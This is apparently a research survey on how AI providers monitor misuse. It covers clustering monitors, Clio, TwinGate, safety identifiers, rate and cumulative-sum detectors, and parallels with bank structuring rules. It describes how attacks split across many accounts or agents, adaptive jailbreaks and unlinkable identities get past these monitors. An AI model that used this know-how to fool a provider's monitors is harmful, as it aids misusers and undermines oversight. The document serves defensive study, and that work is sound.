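With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the buffer raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. Collecting the evidence apparently isn't enough if the judge can't detect what the queries have in common. The best AUC overall rose by 0.10, from Llama Guard's 0.76 without the buffer to Llama 3 70B's 0.86 with it.

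Precision fell as the simulated misusers mixed more harmless queries in with the harmful ones. To see why, suppose that half of all harmful queries and 5% of harmless ones look suspicious (both figures are invented).

| Account | Suspicious-looking queries, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Honest user, 40 queries | 2 |
| Misuser, 20 harmful and 20 harmless | 11 |
| Honest user, 400 queries | 20 |
| Misuser, 20 harmful and 380 harmless | 29 |

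The misuser has 5.5 times as many suspicious-looking queries as the honest user when histories are short, but only about 1.5 times as many when they are long. Both buffers are then at least two-thirds full. The misuser's buffer keeps the ten best pieces of evidence, which a window of recent queries might have lost, but it also holds 19 false alarms, and the judge has to find the pattern among them.

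The simulated users were random samples of 10 to 400 queries, whereas real people's queries are shaped by their projects and habits. Most real customers never ask about dangerous biology, which should make them easier to clear than the harmless users in this test. A working biologist might be harder to clear, because their questions would all be about the same few subjects. The method also depends on the provider recognising returning users, which it often can't do when the customer is a company with its own users.

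### Warnings, blocks and user identifiers

OpenAI's published API rules show how a provider can act on an account's history. Besides the warning email and the loss of access after repeated high-risk requests, they include two measures aimed at individual users. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can withhold the reply until it passes extra checks. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it can block that user's safety identifier from its models. It cannot currently unblock individual identifiers.

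The customer supplies the identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a fixed code that doesn't reveal the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID instead, but then the same person gets a new identifier with every session. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a customer who uses two has to send the same code to both. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Anthropic and Meta also accept such identifiers.

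Customers have a strong reason to provide user identifiers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily cut off the customer's entire organisation if it hasn't sent identifiers. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The customer can appeal if it needs access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

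OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it can't read the requests later. The thresholds for repeated activity still apply, so OpenAI must keep some count of past flags even though it doesn't keep the text.

When people use ChatGPT directly, OpenAI can temporarily suspend their accounts or close them for repeated misuse. It may warn users first, and it lists abnormal usage patterns among the possible reasons for a warning.

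None of these documents gives a recall or false-positive rate, though OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating its cybersecurity thresholds and that they will sometimes catch legitimate security work. Monitoring accounts is also less effective when blocked users can easily return under another name. OpenAI tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and suggests requiring a login, or a credit card or ID card where the risk is higher.

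### One attack across many accounts

Monitoring each account separately does little against someone who has many accounts. In May 2026, another team led by Davis Brown measured this problem by building an attack system. A supervisor, the open model gpt-oss-120b, received a complete hacking task and split it among GPT-5.2 agents. Each agent received only its own piece and worked in a separate context, as if it belonged to a different account.

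On ten hard tasks from CyBench, the supervisor solved none alone and 37% to 40% with up to ten agents. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% alone and gained little from the agents. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's context at a time, caught about 20% of these attacks at modest false-positive rates, but it caught nearly all of the attacks that split a task within a single conversation.

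### How an online monitor links the pieces

The defence that Brown and colleagues propose handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, here GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. The new request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
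4. The cluster stores the request and its score, unless it already contains a copy.
5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has built up enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it. All other requests go through.

The comparison in step 3 is a dot product. If e is the new request's list and c is the centre of a cluster, their similarity is

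e · c = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + e₃c₃ + …

For example, the two-number lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so they are close, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so they are unrelated. Real embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Suppose someone spreads an attack on a company's server over three accounts while two honest people also use the service. A request joins a cluster if the similarity is at least 0.7. The judge steps in once a cluster contains at least three earlier requests with scores of 0.3 or more and its three highest scores, including the new one, add up to at least 1.2. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

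| Request | Score | Closest cluster | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Account A asks which programs a company's server runs | 0.4 | None yet | Starts cluster 1 |
| 2. Account B asks for a soup recipe | 0 | Cluster 1, similarity 0.1 | Starts cluster 2 |
| 3. Account C asks whether one of the server's programs is out of date | 0.4 | Cluster 1, similarity 0.8 | Joins cluster 1, total 0.8 |
| 4. Account D, a student, asks how servers check passwords | 0.3 | Cluster 1, similarity 0.7 | Joins cluster 1, total 1.1 |
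| 5. Account E asks for a password to be tested on the company's server | 0.5 | Cluster 1, similarity 0.8 | Joins cluster 1, top three total 1.3, goes to the judge |

A standard monitor that refuses requests at 0.8 would allow all five. But the judge can compare request 5 with requests 1, 3 and 4 and detect that three accounts have sent requests involving the same server. It can refuse only request 5, because the model has already answered the others.

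The student did nothing wrong, but request 5 would have gone through if request 4 hadn't been one of the three suspicious earlier entries in the cluster. The student's next question about passwords may land in the same cluster and go to the judge too. Whether the student gets an answer then depends on the judge recognising that the student's account is different from the others.

Clustering mainly saves time. If the provider has stored a million earlier requests, comparing a new one with each of them takes a million dot products, but comparing it with 2,000 clusters of those requests takes only 2,000. The last step needs a lot of computation per request, but the total stays low because few requests reach it.

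### How well the online monitor works

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused any request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
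| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Online | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The clearest gain is in the last two rows, where both monitors catch 85% of attacks but the online one disturbs fewer than half as many honest users. The gap of about 11 percentage points at the stricter setting is less certain because it amounts to five or six attacks out of 50, and the researchers changed only the harmless traffic when they repeated the test five times.

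Even at the stricter setting, 1.47% of harmless conversations run into a refusal, which is about 400 in a stream with 27,200 of them.

At the more sensitive setting, the online monitor also caught attacks sooner. By one measure of the slowest detections, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Part of this improvement comes from the researchers including missed attacks in the average at their full length, which makes a monitor that misses fewer attacks look faster even if it is no quicker with the ones it catches.

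About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with a standard monitor. The remaining 1% or so were delayed because the judge had to read them.

Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the table doesn't show this directly because the comparisons use different false-positive rates. This is to be expected, since more harmless requests end up in the same clusters as the attack, just as a long history fills an account's buffer with false alarms. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each distributed attack, so its results could be worse than any in the table.

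The kind of harmless traffic matters as well as the amount. Most of it was ordinary programming and web browsing, which looks different from hacking. Security firms that test their clients' defences would produce clusters that look much more like an attack, so the overall false-positive rate is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would refuse these firms.

Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions and found that one attack could be split across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous old requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters at once, removes duplicates and gives the judge the most suspicious entries first.

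Surprisingly, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people who write them try variations of the same prompt in session after session, even when they switch accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, extra text helped only up to a few thousand words.

That benefit may not last once attackers know about the monitor. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor of this kind cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but that attacks adapted to the monitor still succeeded.

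### Grouping conversations after the fact

A provider that doesn't need an answer within a second can group conversations more thoroughly. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a tool for learning how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works on a large batch at once:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done.
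2. An embedding model converts the summaries into lists of numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups.
4. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category such as writing and move down to narrower ones.

K-means begins with k provisional centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. This reduces the total

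Σ ‖e_i − c(i)‖²

where e_i is the list for conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its group. The online monitor has to place each request as it arrives, but k-means can move a conversation to another group when later ones reveal a better fit.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

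Clio has found misuse that gave message-level filters nothing to flag. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the near-identical requests formed a large group that stood out. Investigators looked into the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them to produce spam, and banned them. Another large group came from accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

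Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text. Clio still grouped their conversations because it compares meaning.

The same groups can reveal mistakes in message-level filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups in which these ratings disagreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers, which judged each conversation separately. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, people with programming questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. But they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

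Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically because they appear in a suspicious group. A small number of authorised staff review the conversations first, which makes sense given that a group can include innocent people who happen to share a topic. It also means that Clio can't stop an attack in progress. (Its safety runs also drop some of the privacy protections that apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research, since investigators need to know which accounts are involved.)

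Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for detecting rare misuse, even when the misuse is extreme. One person planning an attack doesn't form a group, so the absence of a suspicious group doesn't prove that there is no misuse.

Clio and the online monitor both group similar texts, so they are better suited to detecting repeated outputs than a harmful task split into different parts. Five thousand fake reviews resemble each other, but the fictitious remote worker's cover letter, work history and interview answers don't. Both tools will group the cover letter with thousands of honest cover letters and the interview answers with honest interview answers, with nothing to connect the two. The online monitor can work on hacking because the pieces of an attack often share a target or a piece of software. It would probably do worse on a plan whose parts have no subject in common.

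### Teaching a monitor which parts belong together

One possible solution is to train the embedding model to place parts of the same harmful plan close together even when their wording and subject differ. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a monitor that uses no account information.

TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers. An ordinary embedding model produces the first, which represents what the text says. A specially trained model produces the second, which is supposed to represent what the text is for. The monitor then follows three rules:

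- If the request says nearly the same thing as an earlier one, repeat the earlier decision.
- Otherwise, if its purpose is close to that of any earlier request, block it.
- Otherwise, allow it.

For the second model, the researchers collected 8,681 harmful goals and had other models split each one into parts. During training, each part i of a harmful goal contributes a loss

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

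Here z is the list of numbers for a request, and P(i) is the set of other training examples in the batch with the same harmful goal as example i. The outer sum runs over every p in P(i), the inner sum over every example j in the batch except i, and τ is a constant. The loss gets smaller as example i moves towards the examples that share its goal and away from the rest.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains only one other part of the same plan and one harmless request. If part i has a similarity of 0.8 to the related part and 0.2 to the harmless request, the loss is 0.26. If the similarities are reversed, the loss is 1.46, and training adjusts the model to change them.

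TwinGate's training uses harmless requests only to push harmful ones away from them. It never pulls two harmless requests together, even when they belong to the same innocent project. If it did, an ordinary person's second question would land close to the first, and TwinGate would block it.

The monitor blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful plans it hadn't trained on, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, so a misuser typically got one or two answers before being blocked. When the researchers required two matching earlier requests before blocking instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 73%, and with three it fell to 51%.

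An embedding model without the special training did far worse, which confirms that the parts of a plan often have little in common on the surface. Under the first rule, though, if TwinGate wrongly blocks a common question once, it will keep blocking everyone who asks nearly the same thing.

Running on four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second, about ten times as many as the filters that rely on larger language models. Memory is a tighter limit than speed. One processor with 40 gigabytes could store about 6 million past requests before it slowed down sharply. At 1,000 requests per second, it would reach that point after 100 minutes.

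Sun and colleagues found that merging similar old entries let the monitor keep working well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, which would stretch those 100 minutes to almost seven hours. A provider can also buy more memory. But the espionage campaign Anthropic discovered lasted weeks, and a monitor would need to store a great deal to connect the campaign's first request with its last.

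### When honest users ask for the same parts

The harmless requests in the TwinGate test came from general collections of chats and instructions, so few of them would have exactly matched a request made as part of a harmful plan. This makes the monitor's task much easier than it might be in practice, where honest people often make the same requests as people carrying out such a plan.

Four months later, a group with the same lead author tested that harder case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They assume that a misuser can send each request from an identity that the provider can't connect to the others. They ask how well even an ideal monitor could do if it had a perfect understanding of what each request provides and a complete record of everything that came before.

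Suppose a plan has three parts, and the misuser asks for each one once from a new account. In the same period, honest people with new accounts ask for the first part 50 times, the second 40 times and the third 20 times. If nothing distinguishes the misuser's request from the honest ones, a monitor can only block the misuser as often as it blocks everyone else. Its cheapest option is to concentrate on the third part. If it blocks B of the 20 honest requests on average, the best it can do is to reduce the misuser's chance of success to

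max(0, 1 − B/D)

where D is 20. Blocking 5 honest requests leaves the misuser with a 75% chance. Stopping the misuser completely means blocking all 20. With several plans to stop, D is the sum of the smallest counts, one from each plan, provided that the plans have no parts in common.

Memory gives the monitor no advantage over a message-level filter here, because the provider doesn't know whose history a request belongs to.

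It helps if the monitor can recognise honest users. If most of the 20 honest requests come from long-standing customers, the monitor can let those through and be strict with newcomers. To stop every attack in the researchers' data, an ideal monitor had to refuse 17.5% of the honest requests for the same parts when everyone was new, but only about 0.8% when honest users kept returning under the same accounts. Much of this advantage disappears if a blocked misuser can freely try again.

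The team also tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best monitor that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate and a version of the online clustering monitor stopped no attacks. For comparison, a hypothetical monitor that knew who was collecting the answers stopped every attack with no false alarms.

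These results are probably too pessimistic about the two monitors. The adapted clustering monitor gave nearly every request the same score, so it may not have reproduced the original well. TwinGate was trained on short questions about general subjects, and the tested version cut off the ends of long programming requests. The researchers also picked tasks for which they could produce at least ten harmless requests for every part, whereas a real plan may well include a part that almost nobody else wants.

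The mathematical result holds however good the monitors are, but it assumes that accounts are impossible to link. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, few harmless users were doing anything that resembled hacking, so a cluster of suspicious requests was good evidence of misuse by itself. Real traffic falls between these two cases. A cluster monitor should be most useful against plans with at least one unusual part, and least useful against plans that consist entirely of everyday requests.

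For everyday requests, a better language model won't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable way to link identities, or has to make new identities harder to create. Payment details and identity checks can do both, though they also keep out some honest people. A five-minute check is a small nuisance for someone opening one account, but someone who needs 5,000 accounts would spend more than 400 hours on the checks. Attackers can avoid them by using stolen API keys, because the rightful owners have already passed.

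## Monitors that watch patterns of use instead of text

When every part of a harmful plan is an everyday request, the wording gives a monitor almost no evidence of harm. The provider still knows when each request arrived, which account sent it, which tools an agent called and who paid. Banks and network engineers have used similar behaviour signals for decades. But each signal also matches honest people who use the service in the same way.

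### The main behaviour signals

The simplest signal is the request rate. A very high rate, as in the espionage campaign, shows that software is sending the requests. Someone may be sending bulk spam, automating hacking, or collecting answers in bulk to copy a model, but a historian could just as well be using a model to label a million newspaper articles.

Software that runs slowly may still be detectable by its regular timing. One measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests (how much they typically vary) divided by the average gap. A script that sends a request every ten minutes scores close to 0, while requests that arrive at random score about 1. People often score higher because they send a few messages in a row and then pause for a long time. But a harmless program that summarises a shop's new customer reviews every ten minutes also scores close to 0.

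Near-duplicate requests suggest that someone is filling in a template, as with a batch of fake reviews. A program can find them without understanding them. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of three words, say, and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

J = (number of runs in both A and B) / (number of runs in either)

If two requests have 20 runs each and share 16, J is 16/24, or 0.67. Honest users produce high values too. Customer-service software typically puts the same long instructions before every question, and a teacher who wants feedback on 120 essays may send the same request 120 times. This signal is partly behavioural and partly content-based, because a program has to process the text, although it can store hashes of the runs instead of the words.

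The order of an agent's tool calls can reveal an attack whose individual steps look normal. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent tests passwords and then immediately copies a whole database in 10% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary runs. Seeing that sequence multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. A monitor that checks for such sequences needs only the names and order of the tools, unlike monitors that judge an agent's actions. Authorised penetration tests often follow the same order, so the signal is of little use at a security firm.

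Monitors can also look for patterns in how users respond to refusals. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists repeated attempts to get around refusals among the signs of misuse that an application should monitor. The provider already has a record of what it refused, so this signal takes little extra work to collect. But it can also flag legitimate users, such as someone who rewords a question about proteins after an overcautious filter blocks it.

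A cumulative total, such as the number of answers an account has collected in a month, reveals slow extraction that never looks unusual on any one day. The total also grows for every loyal customer, so a provider has to compare it with the totals for accounts of similar age and type.

Shared payment or network details can link accounts that have nothing else in common. If one card pays for 300 accounts, one operator probably controls them, although an employer may be paying for its staff. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because thousands of students at a university may have the same one. These details can also point investigators to the wrong people. In Anthropic's cases of stolen API keys, the payment records belonged to the victims.

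### Adding up small excesses

A fixed rate limit blocks or flags an account that sends more than a set number of requests in a set period. Suppose a certain type of account averages 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the provider sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 160. Someone who sends 140 requests every day never reaches the limit.

A cumulative-sum detector can catch this user. Engineers use it in factories to notice when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. It first converts each day's use x_t into the number of standard deviations above the average:

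z_t = (x_t − μ) / σ

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. It then updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k makes an ordinary user's total drift back towards zero. Because the total can't fall below zero, a quiet month doesn't offset a later burst of activity.

In the table, k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 5. The steady user is always two standard deviations above normal, so S rises by 1.5 a day. The other user has one busy day before a deadline.

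| Day | Steady user: requests | Steady user: S | Deadline user: requests | Deadline user: S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 140 | 1.5 | 170 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 140 | 3.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 140 | 4.5 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 140 | 6.0 (alarm) | 100 | 1.5 |

The cumulative sum flags the steady user on the fourth day and never flags the deadline user. The fixed limit stops the deadline user on the first day but lets the steady user continue indefinitely.

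The detector also caps how much anyone can take over a longer period. To avoid setting off the alarm over T days, an account that starts at zero must keep its total excess below kT + 5 standard deviations. For 30 days that is 20 standard deviations, or 400 requests above the normal 3,000. The fixed limit allows an excess of 60 requests a day, or 1,800 over the same 30 days.

Real use varies from day to day, so the time to an alarm varies too. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, gives the average time for the same settings and for a fixed limit at three standard deviations.

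| Average use, in standard deviations above normal | Periods until alarm, fixed limit | Periods until alarm, cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting excesses much faster than the fixed limit does, but it is slower to detect big jumps. The choice of k determines which excesses it catches best. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift one wants to detect, so a k of 0.5 is tuned to users one standard deviation above normal. A provider mainly worried about the steady user in the example would choose 1.

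The rate of one false alarm every 465 days applies to each account. JMP's version also sounds an alarm for unusually low use, so a monitor that ignores low use would have about half as many false alarms, or one per account every 930 days. With a million accounts, it would still flag more than 1,000 honest users a day. The true number would probably be higher, because these figures assume that each day's use is independent of the last, while real projects bring several busy days in a row.

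Normal use is also hard to define. A provider can compare each account with its own history, but new accounts have none, and a growing business looks suspicious every month. If the provider instead compares accounts with each other, its biggest customers always look suspicious.

A fixed limit is still useful despite its blind spot. It takes effect immediately, customers can plan around it, and slowing someone down doesn't accuse them of anything. A cumulative-sum alarm makes more sense as a reason to review an account than to block it.

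### Starting from the total

Neither method helps much when an operator spreads the work over so many accounts that each stays close to normal. The abnormality may then be detectable only in the total across accounts. The method in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first looks for distorted totals, without any information about who contributed to them, and then looks for accounts that appear repeatedly in the distorted periods.

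They tested it on product ratings. For each product and period, the first stage receives only the number of ratings at each level from one to five stars, and compares this with the product's usual mix. It measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one mix into the other. Any small sample differs somewhat from the usual mix by chance, so the method subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce on average:

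d_t = distance in period t − distance expected by chance

Suppose a kettle normally gets half four-star and half five-star ratings, and its ten newest ratings are all five stars. Half of the new ratings would have to move by one star to restore the usual mix, so the distance is 0.5. The expected distance for ten honest ratings is about 0.12, so d is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. If the new ratings had been five four-star and five five-star ratings, the distance would have been 0 and d would have been −0.12.

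In the second stage, every account gets a score that adds up d over the periods in which it took part:

S_u = Σ a_{u,t} d_t

where a_{u,t} is the number of ratings that account u gave in period t. An account with one rating in each of three periods like the kettle's distorted one scores about 1.13. An account with one rating in a distorted period and two in typical ones scores about 0.13. Being active isn't suspicious in itself, because honest periods have a d that averages zero.

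In a simulation where fake accounts were exactly as active as honest ones, the score separated the two groups perfectly when the campaign ran in 20% of the periods. Its AUC fell to 0.74 when the campaign ran in 90% of the periods, and to chance when it ran in all of them, because honest users then took part in distorted periods as often as the fake accounts did.

The harder tests used real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In selected blocks of 30 reviews, the researchers changed six lower ratings to five stars and assigned those reviews to invented accounts. They compared each fake account with an imaginary one that had the same history in an unaltered copy of the data. When each account had reviewed eight products, the fake one scored higher in 74% of pairs.

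The method did better against a subtler manipulation that made ratings more extreme but left the average unchanged, such as by turning a three and a four into a two and a five. It put only 9% of pairs in the wrong order, or 3% with a different measure of distance. Fewer than 56% of the altered blocks had become more distorted by the first measure. After eight products, though, even this weak evidence was enough to identify the right account 91% of the time.

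The results were weaker against real accounts. Guo and colleagues ranked the fakes among about 1.68 million historical reviewers, some of whom may also be fraudsters. An investigator working down the list would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the fakes. Ranking accounts by their number of reviews would have reduced that to 907, because few real customers had reviewed as many as eight of the products.

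Another problem is that products, customers and their tastes change over time, and the method counts this change as distortion. In later blocks of reviews that the researchers hadn't altered, d averaged about 0.10 instead of zero, which is more than the 0.08 that six fake ratings added.

Small manipulations can make a fake account look less suspicious than an honest one. In blocks of reviews that each had at least nine ratings below five stars, replacing three of those ratings with five stars gave an AUC of 0.18, far below chance. The change probably brought unusually critical blocks closer to the product's normal mix of ratings. Replacing nine gave an AUC of 0.84.

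The second stage also works only when the same accounts appear repeatedly. When the same fake ratings were spread over accounts that each appeared only once, the AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. A shop could therefore notice that five thousand fake reviews had distorted its ratings but be unable to tell which accounts wrote them. Combining methods helps somewhat. On a mixture of two kinds of campaign, the score alone had an AUC of 0.62, a check for accounts that repeatedly review the same products had 0.75, and the two together had 0.87.

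The researchers don't claim to know the precision or recall of their method in practice. An AI provider would also need its own equivalent of the star ratings, perhaps the mix of topics people ask about in an hour. That mix changes with the news and school holidays, so a stable reference could be harder to find than it is for kettle ratings.

### What banks learned from small deposits

Banks have long dealt with people who split something large into innocent-looking pieces. Since 1972, banks in the United States have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. A customer with $30,000 could avoid the report by making four deposits of $7,500. In 1987 the Treasury therefore told banks to add up each person's cash transactions over the day and apply the reporting threshold to the total.

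Splitting cash to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is illegal even if the money came from a legal source. The legal definition covers any amount, at one or more banks, over one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. Banks must file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect structuring. But a list of deposits doesn't show the depositor's purpose. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), joint guidance from the Treasury's financial crime bureau and four bank regulators, says that deposits close to $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

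FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in one year. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

The 19 banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept records, law enforcement typically followed up on 4% of the reports. Very roughly, one alert in 600 led to follow-up. Structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type, and 3,545 structuring reports led to follow-up. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter rules. Its figures also understate how much investigators use the reports, because investigators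 can search the database without contacting the bank.

The IRS's figures are more favourable. Of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7% began with a bank filing (IRS, 2026). In two-thirds of the investigations, the main suspect had at least one cash report, and nearly nine in ten of those suspects had a report that combined several transactions. The 11.7% is better evidence that filings help investigators. Restaurants and petrol stations produce cash reports all the time, so finding one about a suspect doesn't show that it helped.

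A user survey is even weaker evidence. About 90% of those who replied called the data valuable, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that law enforcement will always value more information and that the survey shows little about how agencies use the data.

The best evidence about false alarms comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. IRS agents had been seizing money from people whose deposits looked like structuring. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where the auditors could determine its source. The owners included jewellers, restaurants, petrol stations and scrap dealers, and most had no tax violation either. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that 231 such cases cost the owners $17.3 million.

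Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime whatever the source of the money, so not all of these cases were false alarms in the legal sense. But some owners may not have been trying to avoid a report. In 54 cases, they gave reasonable explanations for keeping deposits under $10,000, and in most of them the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked the explanation. Agents had generally seized the money based on the pattern of deposits, before asking the owner about it. In 2014, after press reports about the seizures, the IRS changed its policy to pursue only money from illegal sources, except in special circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

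The 91% shows what can happen when an agency acts on a pattern alone. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate of the banks' monitors, because the Justice Department had encouraged agents to look for quick seizures instead of slow investigations of drug trafficking or money laundering.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that a limit adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the limit (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The IRS has an argument for keeping it where it is, since in nearly half of the investigations the agency opened in 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000. Limits on the use of AI could become outdated much sooner,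 as customers replace one person typing with dozens of agents.

A US law lets banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, which gives them a way to deal with customers who spread deposits over several institutions. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but judging by FinCEN's figures, only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mention such sharing.

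### Why providers combine patterns with text

A monitor that only counts requests ignores the text, so it doesn't have to process anyone's medical questions. A request rate also means the same thing in Welsh as in English, whereas a classifier trained mostly on English may misjudge Welsh. The volume and timing of messages are still available when a user and a model communicate in a code that no filter can read, or when an attack is too new for any classifier to recognise.

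The privacy advantage is smaller than it looks, because patterns of use also reveal personal information. Long conversations with a chatbot at four every morning reveal something about a user even if nobody reads them. Bank reports contain names and amounts rather than private conversations, but the Cato Institute argues that the authorities should have needed a warrant for each of the 63.9 million searches they made of this data in a year.

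The main weakness of behaviour signals is that they don't reveal a user's purpose. A money launderer and a jeweller may make the same deposits. Behaviour signals are also useless against harm that needs only one answer, because someone who asks a single question about making a weapon has an ordinary request rate.

The content of prompts and outputs can often reveal a purpose that the pattern of use does not. *Living Off the LLM* (2025), a paper on how hackers might exploit language models inside a company, recommends filtering prompts and setting alerts for unusual access times and volumes. Combining the two kinds of evidence can help a lot when they are independent. As an example with invented figures, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, an unusual pattern multiplies the odds of misuse by 50, and suspicious text multiplies them by 20. An account with an unusual pattern then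 has about a 0.5% chance of belonging to a misuser, and suspicious text raises that to about 9%.

| Evidence about an account | Chance of misuse |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% |
| Suspicious text only | 0.2% |
| Unusual pattern only | 0.5% |
| Both | 9% |

Security firms will often set off both signals for the same innocent reason, so the real gain would be smaller for them. A provider that always required both signals would also miss more misuse. If each signal independently catches half of all misusers, requiring both would catch only a quarter.

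A better arrangement is to let clearly dangerous text trigger a block by itself, and to use patterns to choose which other accounts to read more closely. Anthropic's way of finding model copiers is similar to this use of patterns. The arrangement also limits the intrusion, since a person never reads the conversations from most accounts.

Banks work similarly: software raises alerts, and staff try to explain them. An investigator quoted in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* considers the written explanation the most important part of a suspicious activity report. Deposits below the reporting threshold may or may not be suspicious, so she wants to know why the bank thinks these are, for example because they don't fit the customer's business.

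## What monitoring costs and how to set its limits

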